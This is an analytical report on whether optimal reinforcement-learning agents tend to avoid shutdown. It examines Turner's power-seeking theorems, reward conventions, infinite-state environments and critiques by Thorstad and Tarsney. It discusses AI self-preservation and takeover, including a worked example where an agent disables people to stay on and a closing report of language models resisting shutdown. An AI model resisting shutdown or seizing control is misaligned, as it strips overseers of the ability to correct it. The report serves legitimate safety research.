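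| The world freezes, and only its configuration matters | 0% (ties for best in 2.0%) | 0% (always ties) |
| The world keeps changing, and only its configuration matters | 0% | 0% |

The last row assumes that a running agent can produce and maintain any configuration, so nothing people do after shutdown could give it more reward. If people would produce one additional configuration after shutdown that the agent can't produce itself, shutting down is best with probability 1/(m + 1). For m = 50 that is 2.0%, the same as for a single Off state. Modeling shutdown as one state with an independent reward therefore amounts to assuming that it leads to one outcome the agent can't get any other way.

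### Ending with a reward of zero

In reinforcement learning, shutdown often means the end of an episode, after which the agent collects no reward. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes the usual way to model this, a terminal (or absorbing) state with a reward of zero. The theorem on cycles lets the reward of Off vary along with the others, so fixing it at zero changes the count.

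If the agent can stay in any of k live states and there are no other non-dominated live RSDs, then Off is strictly best exactly when all k live rewards are negative. If the rewards are drawn independently from a continuous distribution symmetric about 0, this happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ. In the last column of the next table, each live reward is instead negative with probability 90%.

| Live states | Off has its own IID reward | Off is 0, live rewards symmetric | Off is 0, 90% of live rewards negative |
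| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.1% | 34.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.003% |

If rewards are symmetric around 0 and there is more than one live state, the convention of giving Off a reward of 0 makes shutdown even less attractive than it is in the theorem's model, because the best of many live rewards is almost certainly above 0. But Off is never best if all live rewards are positive, and always best if they are all negative, no matter how many live states there are.

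The six-state graph adds a condition because the agent can also alternate between L1 and L2. With symmetric rewards, Off is best if R1, R2, L1 and the sum of L1 and L2 are all negative. The probability of this is 3/32, or 9.4%, compared with 23.5% when all rewards, including Off's, were drawn uniformly.

If we ignore L2 and Start, there are six ways to assign rewards of −1, −2 and −3 to L1, R1 and R2. Off, with a reward of 0, is best in all six. The proof of the shutdown corollary would swap Off's reward with that of a live state, for example giving Off −1 and the live state 0. The convention forbids this swap, so neither that proof nor Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies.

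Fixing Off at 0 doesn't rule out any preference between endings. We can take any reward function, subtract Off's reward from every state, and get one that satisfies the convention and has the same optimal policies. After the swap, for instance, we can add 1 to every reward. Off then has 0 again, and the live states have 1, −1 and −2. Doing this for the whole orbit produces four sets of live rewards:

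- −1, −2 and −3
- 1, −1 and −2
- 2, 1 and −1
- 3, 2 and 1

Off is best only under the first of these four. The corollary still holds for someone who considers all four equally likely, but a designer who penalizes every step has chosen the first.

Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that no reward is negative plays a similar role. Their agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so shutting down has a long-run average reward of zero, whatever the size of the shutdown reward.

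Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, derived the zero from a definition of death. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. The probabilities its model assigns to the possible next observations may add up to less than 1, and they interpreted the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions. They proved that each policy has the same value under this model as in an environment where the missing probability leads to a permanent death-state with a reward of 0, because the death-state adds only zeros to the expected total. An agent can therefore behave as if death had a reward of 0 without representing death or its reward.

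They then considered an agent that knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain death. When rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids that action, provided that another action has nonzero value. When they are bounded and negative, it seeks death. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore reverses its behaviour. In the six-state graph, the same shift leaves behaviour unchanged, because it lowers Off's reward too. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the zero-reward absorbing state and death-seeking under negative rewards among the known consequences of this interpretation.

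The effect also causes practical problems in imitation learning, where a program infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) distinguishes a survival bias, which comes from positive rewards, from a termination bias, which comes from negative ones. Either can make an agent look competent for the wrong reason. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests, includes two environments that expose the problem. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. An algorithm that gives every state a negative reward, whatever the demonstrations, does well in the −1 environment and badly in the +1 environment.

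*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes learning a reward for the absorbing state instead of fixing it at zero. The method marks absorbing states with an extra indicator in the data, so that it can learn from the demonstrations whether the expert wanted the episode to end. If the learned reward is r, the ending adds γr/(1 − γ) to the agent's total. For r = 0.6 and γ = 0.9 this is 5.4, the same as the value of shutting down from Start when Off had a reward of 0.6. Learning the reward thus restores the kind of Off state that the shutdown corollary assumes. The demonstrations also provide evidence about that state's reward, and a count over permutations does not use this evidence.

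### Agents that don't compare lives of different lengths

All of these models give the agent one reward function that ranks shutting down against staying on. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) aim to train agents that don't rank the two. Under their condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent may prefer one trajectory to another only if both have the same length, meaning the same time until shutdown. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent that prefers an option always chooses it, and an agent without a preference chooses at random.

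No single utility function can represent such an agent. Suppose it prefers short trajectory A to short trajectory B, but has no preference between A and long trajectory C, or between B and C. A utility function would have to give A and B the same value as C while giving A a higher value than B, which is impossible.

The agent therefore falls outside the theorem's assumptions. In the six-state graph, time continues in Off, so every path is infinitely long. If we instead let a path end at shutdown, a POST agent has no preference between Off and any live path, though it can still prefer staying at R2 to staying at R1. Permuting rewards can change its ranking of the live paths but can't create a preference for or against shutdown.

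To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues repeat the same small task many times and reduce the reward for lengths that the agent has chosen often. If there are two possible lengths and the agent has chosen the short one twice, then in the third round the short length earns 0.9 times the normal reward and the long one earns 1.11 times. The agent can't tell the rounds apart, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the optimal policy chooses each length equally often and collects as much reward as possible for each length.

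Thornley and colleagues tested the method in grids with coins and a button that delays the end of the round. The agents learned to collect coins effectively at each round length and to choose between lengths at random. Thornley and colleagues argue that this doesn't mean the agents would choose at random whether to resist shutdown once deployed, because a deployed agent chooses only between gambles over lengths, never between guaranteed lengths. They argue that under plausible further conditions a POST agent won't accept any loss to shift probability from one length to another, and so won't resist shutdown.

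Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes the agent give up too many coins. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in a short round and ten if it presses the delay button. A neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always presses it and gets ten. Both receive the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each agent only with the best possible result for the length it chose. Thornley and colleagues report that neutral agents need only a little extra training to collect coins effectively, but Thorstad's objection is about the coins lost, and that loss grows without limit as the longer round offers more of them. Thorstad also discusses a 2026 follow-up by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that uses deep reinforcement learning.

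## Environments that never return to the same state

All the endings compared so far, whether the agent stays on or is shut down, are cycles that the agent repeats or random mixtures of such cycles. Endings always take this form in an environment with finitely many states. If there are infinitely many states, or if every state includes the date, the agent may never return to the same state.

### A walk along the integers

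Suppose the agent at Start can go to Off or take an endless road, where it can only move from road state n to road state n + 1. An agent on the road visits each state once, so its discounted visit count for state n is γⁿ. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives that state's share of the total, (1 − γ)γⁿ. The shares add up to 1 for every γ below 1, but as γ approaches 1 they spread further along the road and each one tends to 0.

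That list is not an RSD, and it gives the wrong average reward. If every road state has a reward of 1 and Off has 0.6, an agent on the road earns 1 per step, but the dot product of the list's zeros with the rewards is 0. The only RSD available from Start is "always Off", so the shutdown corollary doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues' first definition excludes such cases by requiring finitely many states and actions.

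We can still compare the road with Off directly. If all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the road's average reward is one half with probability 1, so Off is better with probability one half. The odds were the same for a long one-way loop of live states.

### Averages that never settle

The long-run average reward may not exist. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) gives an example in which the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on. The running average falls to 1/3 by the end of each block of zeros and climbs back to about 2/3 by the end of each block of ones. It keeps swinging because each new block is about as long as all the earlier blocks combined. If each block were only one step longer than the last, the average would settle at one half.

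Discounting gives every path a definite value, but the agent's preference may still never settle. Suppose the road pays in doubling blocks and Off has a reward of 0.5. Multiplied by 1 − γ, the value of shutting down from Start is γ/2, and the value of taking the road is

W(γ) = γ − γ² + γ⁴ − γ⁸ + …

| γ | Taking the road | Shutting down | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.995 | 0.5009 | 0.4975 | The road |
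| 0.9975 | 0.4966 | 0.4988 | Shutting down |
| 0.99875 | 0.5021 | 0.4994 | The road |

The alternation never stops as γ approaches 1. The series satisfies W(γ) = γ − γ² + W(γ⁴), so W rises each time we replace γ with its fourth root. Since W is above one half at γ = 0.995, it stays above one half at every value in the sequence of fourth roots that starts there. The series also satisfies W(γ) + W(γ²) = γ, so W is below one half at the square root of each of those values. In a finite environment, by contrast, the set of optimal policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1.

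If Off's reward is lowered to 0.4, every sufficiently farsighted discounting agent takes the road, because W stays close to 1/2. An agent shuts down if it instead judges a path by the lowest level to which the path's running average keeps returning, because on the road that level is 1/3. *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1974) gives an example with countably many states and bounded rewards in which a policy is optimal for every γ near 1 but fails a standard average-cost criterion. This cannot happen in a finite MDP, where every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal.

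Average and discounted reward can disagree even when the average exists. Suppose the agent in the example with blocks that grow by one step each time can shut down at any point and receive 0.4 per step from then on. Staying on averages 0.5 per step, so average reward favours it. But for any fixed γ, the agent eventually faces a run of zeros long enough that shutting down has the higher discounted value. At γ = 0.99, this happens no later than the run of 92 zeros that begins after 4,186 steps. Even if every reward after that run were 1, staying on would be worth only as much as a constant reward of 0.99⁹² ≈ 0.397 per step.

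Hutter proves that average and discounted value agree whenever both limits exist. He takes the discounted limit as one agent ages under a fixed discounting rule, whereas the shutdown theorem takes it as γ approaches 1. He favours rules under which the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Under one such rule, the future value of this road does converge to one half, so an old enough agent would keep going.

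### No best place to stop

Suppose the agent can stay at any state on the road for as long as it likes. "Always n" is then an RSD for every n, but there may be no best one. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 some live state beats Off and another further along beats that one. Off therefore has zero probability of being best, as does any other particular ending. If the agent accepts any ending whose reward is within 0.01 of the highest possible, Off qualifies 1% of the time.

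An agent that always waits for a larger reward may do very badly. In an example of Hutter's, the agent can claim a single reward of (k − 1)/k at any step k. If it lives for m steps, it should wait until step m. If m grows without limit, the agent waits forever and gets nothing. It never shuts down, but it would have done better by shutting down for even a slightly positive reward.

Lookup-table policies may also be too simple. Suppose the road pays nothing, but each road state n has a side room that pays 1 − 1/n per step. From room n, the agent can stay or step out to road state n + 1. An agent following a deterministic lookup table either stays in one room forever, earning less than 1 per step, or leaves every room after one step, averaging at most one half per step. An agent that spends n steps in room n before moving on has an average that tends to 1. The theorem's RSDs come from deterministic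 lookup tables, so they would leave this agent out.

In this example, a randomised lookup table that leaves room n with probability 1/n at each step does equally well. Fisher and Ross (1968), in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes*, found a countable-state problem in which an optimal rule that changes over time beats every stationary rule. Ross also gives a counterexample in *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*, where his definition of a stationary policy allows a fixed randomisation in each state.

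Counting over orbits also becomes uninformative. Suppose the rewards 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on are distributed among Off and the live states, one each. Swapping the rewards of Off and state 1 still turns every arrangement that favours Off into one that favours staying on. But infinitely many arrangements now favour each option, so each option has "at least as many" as the other.

Operations researchers have found conditions under which an average-optimal policy exists in environments with infinitely many states. Sennott (1989), in *Average Cost Optimal Stationary Policies in Infinite State Markov Decision Processes*, gives three conditions on discounted values that guarantee an average-optimal stationary policy. One way to meet them requires a policy under which the agent can get from every state to every other and the average cost of reaching a certain state is finite. *Denumerable State Semi-Markov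 Decision Processes* assumes that there is a finite set of states to which the agent returns in bounded expected time under every stationary policy, and that each such policy has only one recurrent class.

These assumptions are reasonable for queues and inventories, but they fit shutdown badly. An agent can't leave Off, which rules out Sennott's policy. And if the agent can stay forever in either Off or L1, some policies have two recurrent classes. Other sufficient conditions may allow terminal states, but these two restore the average by requiring that the agent can return.

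### States that include a clock or a history

Even the six-state graph never returns to the same state if we add a clock to each state. "Off at step 5" and "Off at step 6" are different states, so Off no longer meets the definition of a terminal state. The same happens if each state records everything that has happened so far. This second construction is very general. *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?* points out that one can treat any environment as an MDP with infinitely many states, and describes features as a mapping from histories to states.

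A clock doesn't change what is optimal for a goal that ignores it. An agent that gets a reward of 1 in R2 at every time step still goes to R2 and stays there, and we can find its long-run average reward from the graph without the clock. But the clock does enlarge the set of goals that we permute, adding ones such as being in R1 on even-numbered steps and R2 on odd-numbered ones. For those goals, a cycle in the original graph is no longer a single option with a fixed value.

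If the process ends after a fixed number of steps, we can assign a utility to each complete history and count histories instead of cycles. In the next table, the agent makes ten moves from Start. The last column assumes each history's utility is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

| First move | Chance of being best under average reward (uniform rewards on states) | Ten-move histories | Chance of being best with utilities on histories |
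| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | 23.5% | 1 | 0.2% |
| Left | 29.4% | 89 | 14.8% |
| Right | 47.1% | 512 | 85.0% |

The tendency to avoid shutdown is much stronger in environments that never return to the same state. Each extra move nearly doubles the number of histories in which the agent is still running. Paths through what would otherwise be the same cycle count separately, so the tendency can arise even if the agent has only one cycle to stay in, as long as it has choices to make.

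### Goals about what the agent observes

Turner extended his results to this setting, including environments that the agent can't fully observe. The agent takes one of finitely many actions at each step and receives one of finitely many observations, whose probabilities may depend on everything it has done so far. After a fixed number of steps the episode ends, and a utility function assigns a number to the whole sequence of observations. The proof treats each policy as a lottery over observation histories and permutes the utilities of those histories, so it no longer requires Markov states or recurrence.

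His main example is an agent that watches a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels for 50 steps and flips one pixel per step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does later affects what it sees, so only one history is possible. If it flips the second pixel, it has 10,000 choices at each of the 49 remaining steps, which gives 10¹⁹⁶ possible histories. Swapping the death history with each of these in turn shows that, for every utility function, at least 10¹⁹⁶ of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 permuted versions make flipping the second pixel at least as good as flipping the first.

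Turner compares this with rewards on states, using an image of only four pixels. There is still only one possible history if the agent dies, and there are 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹, if it survives. He then models the same environment as an MDP whose states record the image, the time and whether the agent is alive. The final states last forever, so average reward depends only on which one the agent reaches. Survival can lead to 16 final states and death to one, so the guaranteed fraction falls to 16/17.

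In a deterministic environment, any two observation histories can be swapped, so no special symmetry is needed. In a random environment, the problem of exact copies returns, and Turner agreed with a reader that his result doesn't cover every such environment.

Chess programs provide some evidence that counting endings can predict behaviour. Beal and Smith studied programs that assign random values to the positions at the end of their search. One might expect such a program to move at random, however far ahead it looks. In fact, programs that searched more deeply consistently beat those that searched less deeply. A branch with more final positions is more likely to contain an extreme value, so the deeper programs tended to choose moves that left them more legal moves later. Having more legal moves is also an advantage in ordinary chess. (The programs valued positions, not whole histories,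 and they had opponents.)

### Goals about what the agent does

The tendency disappears if utility can also depend on the agent's actions. Suppose the agent chooses A or B twice. If it chooses A first, it switches off and its screen stays dark. If it chooses B first, it stays on, and its second choice determines whether the screen turns red or green.

| First action | Second action | What the agent observes |
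| --- | --- | --- |
| A (shut down) | A | Dark, dark |
| A (shut down) | B | Dark, dark |
| B (stay on) | A | Lit, red |
| B (stay on) | B | Lit, green |

There are three observation histories. Of the six ways to assign them different utilities, shutting down is best in two and staying on is best in four. But there are four action-observation histories, because the first two rows now count separately. Of the 24 ways to assign these different utilities, shutting down and staying on are each best in 12.

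Swapping the first row with the third and the second with the fourth turns any utility function that favours shutting down into one that favours staying on, and repeating the swap restores the original function. Every orbit therefore splits evenly between the two kinds. The argument works for any finite number of steps in a deterministic environment with the same number of actions at every step, because an equal number of action histories follows each first move. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for such utilities will tend to look like "random twitching".

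The split depends on treating a shut-down agent as if it still chose actions. If a switched-off machine takes no actions, the first two rows merge, and staying on is again favoured by four to two. Allowing the actions makes sense for an agent that is locked in a box and can move its arm without affecting anything outside, but less sense for a computer with no power.

### The blog that nobody reads

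One of Turner's critics used this result to argue against the whole theory. *MDPs are not subjective* quotes the example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, the state records all the student's actions, and the graph becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every state. With IID rewards, all states then have the same POWER. The critic argued that such a tiny addition to the world should hardly affect what most goals require.

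Turner replied that adding the log changes which goals are counted. The original reward functions don't depend on the log, so if we carry them over to the larger MDP, they favour avoiding shutdown as often as before. The even split appears only if we also count goals that give unrelated values to worlds that differ only in their logs. He added that an ordinary security camera is not such a log, because a dead agent can't influence what it records. The log in the critic's example would have to keep recording the agent's choices after its destruction.

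The critic answered that the world may already contain such a log. If physics is deterministic and reversible, one can in principle work out the past, including what the agent did, from a complete description of the present. This holds only if different actions always have different effects, so it fails for a dead agent, whose commands have no effect.

Turner's reply seems right about what follows from each list of goals. But the critic's point about size still matters, because almost no goal would distinguish worlds by their logs, just as few would distinguish Dreamland's states. The critic suggested weighting each reward function by how likely we are to encounter an AI that pursues it, which would make the blog nearly irrelevant.

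### If the world is finite after all

One could reply that infinite environments are only of mathematical interest. A computer with b bits of memory has only 2ᵇ memory states, and on standard physical assumptions a bounded region with limited energy has finitely many distinguishable states. Turner similarly points out that minds can consider only finitely many outcomes and plan over a finite horizon.

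This restores the theorem's formal setting, but the cycles may be far too long to matter. Suppose that staying on means going round a loop of 2⁶⁴ states, one for each value of a 64-bit counter. Every state in the first half of the loop has a reward of 1, and every state in the second half has 0. The agent chooses only once, at Start, and Off has a reward of 0.6. The loop's average is one half, so an average-optimal agent shuts down. With L states in the loop, a discounting agent stays on as long as

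1/(1 + γ^(L/2)) > 0.6,

which means that γ is below about 1 − 0.81/L. For this loop, the agent stays on unless γ is within 4.4 × 10⁻²⁰ of 1.

Hutter measures an agent's effective horizon by the number of steps that carry half of its total discount weight, ln 2/ln(1/γ), which is 69 steps at γ = 0.99. At a billion steps per second, one lap of the 64-bit loop takes about 585 years, and one lap of a 100-bit loop takes roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. With any realistic chance of breakdown, the agent would fail long before it finished a lap of the 100-bit loop.

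The appeal to physics also makes it hard to treat shutdown as a terminal state. If the laws are reversible, two different states can't lead to the same next state under the same action. Off leads to itself under every action, so no other state can lead to Off, and an agent could never enter it. Shutdown is therefore not a terminal state in a complete microscopic description of a reversible world. It is terminal only in a coarser description that ignores, for example, the heat and air currents around the switched-off machine.

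A coarser description can also be finite, but it may not be Markov. For example, a camera can produce only finitely many images, and the next image often depends on things the current one doesn't show. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks are partially observable. One option in those tasks is to add the missing history to the state, but then states rarely or never recur. Another is to use the count over observation histories, which requires an end date but no cycles.

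## What the theorem implies for real AI systems

At the end of their paper, Turner and colleagues imagine an intelligent real-world agent that maximises average reward for some objective. Its designers start out in control and plan to deactivate it if it misbehaves. Turner and colleagues warn that this plan might fail, because "average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

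The shutdown corollary supports this warning only if the agent faces a choice like the one at Start and people aren't certain to cut the power eventually, whatever the agent does. "Generally" refers to a count of permuted reward functions, which Thorstad dismisses as motivationally inert.

The phrase "stop us" also goes beyond the mathematics, because an MDP contains only one agent, and people appear only as part of the transition probabilities. An agent that avoids Off might be overpowering someone at the switch or just walking into another room.

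Turner and colleagues then conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They call this an extrapolation and don't prove it. They also say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents.

In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", Turner et al. caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite MDPs, while many real tasks are partially observable and learned policies are rarely optimal. They still expect the main conclusions to generalise, because reinforcement learning researchers are trying to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones.

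### Avoiding shutdown and seeking control

Thorstad argues that the theorem supports a different premise from the one that the case for catastrophic risk most needs, a problem he calls "premise shifting". The case he has in mind is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's, which runs roughly as follows. People will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the agents with wrong goals will seek power over people, and their power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost control, which would be a catastrophe.

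This argument works only if many agents are likely to pursue something to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity. Shutdown avoidance is used later to answer the objection that people could switch off an agent that tried to take over, but it doesn't show that any agent would try.

The formal definition of POWER doesn't fill the gap either. As Thorstad points out, an agent could seek power in this sense to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

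Thorstad considers whether the conjecture about resources could help. An agent that wants to keep its options open might take resources from people, partly to stop them from using those resources to close off its options. But he replies, following Gallow, that disempowering people might also close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. He adds that an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

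One agent can also gain power without another losing it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each then has complete power over the order. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves to future work the question of when disempowering others is useful for most goals.

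### Why shutdown avoidance still matters

One can accept Thorstad's distinction and still worry about shutdown avoidance, because an off switch lets people correct other mistakes. Suppose an agent has no interest in ruling anyone, but its goal is slightly wrong and it does a little harm every day. Its designers can stop the harm once they notice it by switching the agent off. If the agent prevents this, the harm continues for as long as the agent runs.

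Thorstad accepts that shutdown avoidance is an important part of the argument about power-seeking. His version of the premise covers only agents whose goals would disempower humanity if achieved, but the corollary has no such restriction.

This is a good reason to care about the theorem, but we can't infer from the theorem how far an agent would go to stay on. Suppose an agent can avoid shutdown either by persuading people to leave it running or by disabling those people. If both methods work permanently and lead to the same live states, they give the agent the same recurrent state distributions (RSDs), so average reward doesn't favour either method.

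Now suppose that persuasion leaves a 0.01% risk of shutdown at every later step. That path also eventually ends in Off, so an average-optimal agent disables people whenever some live ending is better than Off. With two live endings and IID rewards from a continuous distribution, this happens two thirds of the time. A one-time penalty of a million for disabling people doesn't change the result.

An agent with γ = 0.99 can behave very differently. If staying on earns it 1 more per step than Off, the 0.01% risk lowers its expected total by just under 1. A one-time penalty of 1 for disabling people then makes persuasion the better choice.

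This matters for Thorstad's example of refusing to rob a bank. A reward function can penalize the robbery, but a penalty for a single act doesn't change the average reward unless later states record the act and have lower rewards because of it. In the limit the theorem uses, an agent's reluctance to do something terrible once may therefore have no effect.

### Rewards, goals and trained networks

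So far, this report has treated the reward function as the agent's goal. Turner warns in several notes on his own posts that this is a mistake for trained systems. In one of them, from 2023, he called one of his results irrelevant to alignment. He compares reward to a learning rate, which controls how strongly each piece of experience changes a neural network during training. The trained network does not necessarily pursue reward or anything else the reward function describes. He also warned that real policies are not optimal.

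Despite these warnings, the theorem still shows that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. But it doesn't follow that a system trained on a typical reward function will avoid shutdown. That would follow only if the system had adopted the reward function as its goal and pursued it well enough for the optimal policy to be a guide to its behaviour.

The second requirement is easier to relax. In an earlier exchange with a critic, Turner argued that people can usually think of something better than shutdown for a randomly chosen goal, so a reasonably capable system should be able to as well. Suppose there are 99 live endings and all rewards, including Off's, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Off is the best ending in 1% of cases, and its reward is within 0.05 of the best ending's in 6% of cases. So even an agent that settles for nearly the best ending will usually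 have a reason to avoid Off.

An agent's ignorance of its options can upset the theorem's predictions more than small errors can. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go left, towards two terminal states, or right, towards three. Two of the three states on the right are hard to find, because only one of the agent's 10^(10^10) actions leads to each. If rewards are IID from a continuous distribution, the best terminal state is on the right with probability 3/5. But an agent that hasn't found the two rare actions knows of two terminal states on the left and one on the right, so it goes left with probability 2/3. To predict what a limited agent will do, we have to count the terminal states it knows how to reach.

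The first requirement is harder to replace. Turner's critic suggested that training might be good at producing agents that follow rules about their own actions but bad at producing ones that plan for outcomes. A rule-following agent could earn high rewards without treating survival as a means to an end. Turner agreed at the time that this was important, but doubted that the idealised theory made people reason worse about real systems. He later wrote that the critic had been right to call the focus on optimal policies misguided, and that his work was much less useful because he had not listened.

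He still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to make plans. Applying the theorems to such goals requires evidence about which goals training produces, and Krakovna and Kramar had to make an assumption about this.

Thorstad offers a small piece of evidence from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a bad way of pursuing a badly specified goal. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it were acting on such a goal, because a system that can describe the right action may not choose it.

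### When near-total power is within reach

Tarsney avoids the problem with rewards by assigning utilities directly to final outcomes. His agent chooses between situations, each offering a set of lotteries over those outcomes. He assumes that the agent's utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities and almost never makes all outcomes equally good. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus at least one that isn't a mixture of those, the agent is more likely to choose the first.

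Survival usually fits this description, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery, which a surviving agent could also get by doing nothing.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict all of these choices. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other nine with probability 1/9. In another, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

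An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the first situation, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which situation a random agent is more likely to choose depends on the relative frequency of these kinds of goals, and treating all outcomes alike doesn't determine how common each kind is.

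The ranking problem matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't be in a better situation than that, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a real chance of taking control than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking more is risky.

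He leaves open how often a random agent would seek power if it might fail and end up much worse off. A simple model gives some idea. Suppose an attempt to take control either succeeds, giving the agent an ending worth almost 1, or fails, and people shut the agent down. If the agent doesn't try, it has either one or nine ordinary endings to choose from, with values that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown is worth either 0, the worst possible value, or a random value drawn the same way as those of the ordinary endings. The table gives the probability that trying is the better choice.

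| Chance of success | One ordinary ending, shutdown worth 0 | Nine ordinary endings, shutdown worth 0 | One ordinary ending, shutdown drawn at random | Nine ordinary endings, shutdown drawn at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | below 0.001% | 55% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.2% | 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 39% | 95% | 65% |

The answer ranges from 0.2% to 75% at even odds, depending on what the agent could have without taking control and how bad shutdown would be for it. Good alternatives to taking control make a large difference in every row.

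Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that people have used the idea of instrumental convergence so loosely that they may never have made a meaningful prediction about the real world with it. This criticism does not apply to the theorems, because they define their terms exactly. But anyone who uses them to predict what an AI system will do has to say which endings the system can reach and which goals it is likely to have. Otherwise the prediction is open to the same criticism.

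### Language models and shutdown instructions

The behaviour of current AI systems can neither confirm nor refute a theorem about optimal policies, because we don't know what goals these systems have, if any, or whether their actions are optimal for those goals. Some language models have resisted being shut down in recent tests, which *Instrumental Convergence*, an online research summary, counts as empirical confirmation of the theory. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, report that groups of AI agents acquired resources and internet access in the summer of 2026, but also that agents sacrificed themselves. A model might resist shutdown because it puts finishing its task above obeying an instruction, or because training has given it a tendency to seek power for its own sake, a possibility Taylor (2026) raises in *Misguided power-seeking*.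 A model that complies might have a goal for which shutting down is optimal, or might have learned to follow instructions.
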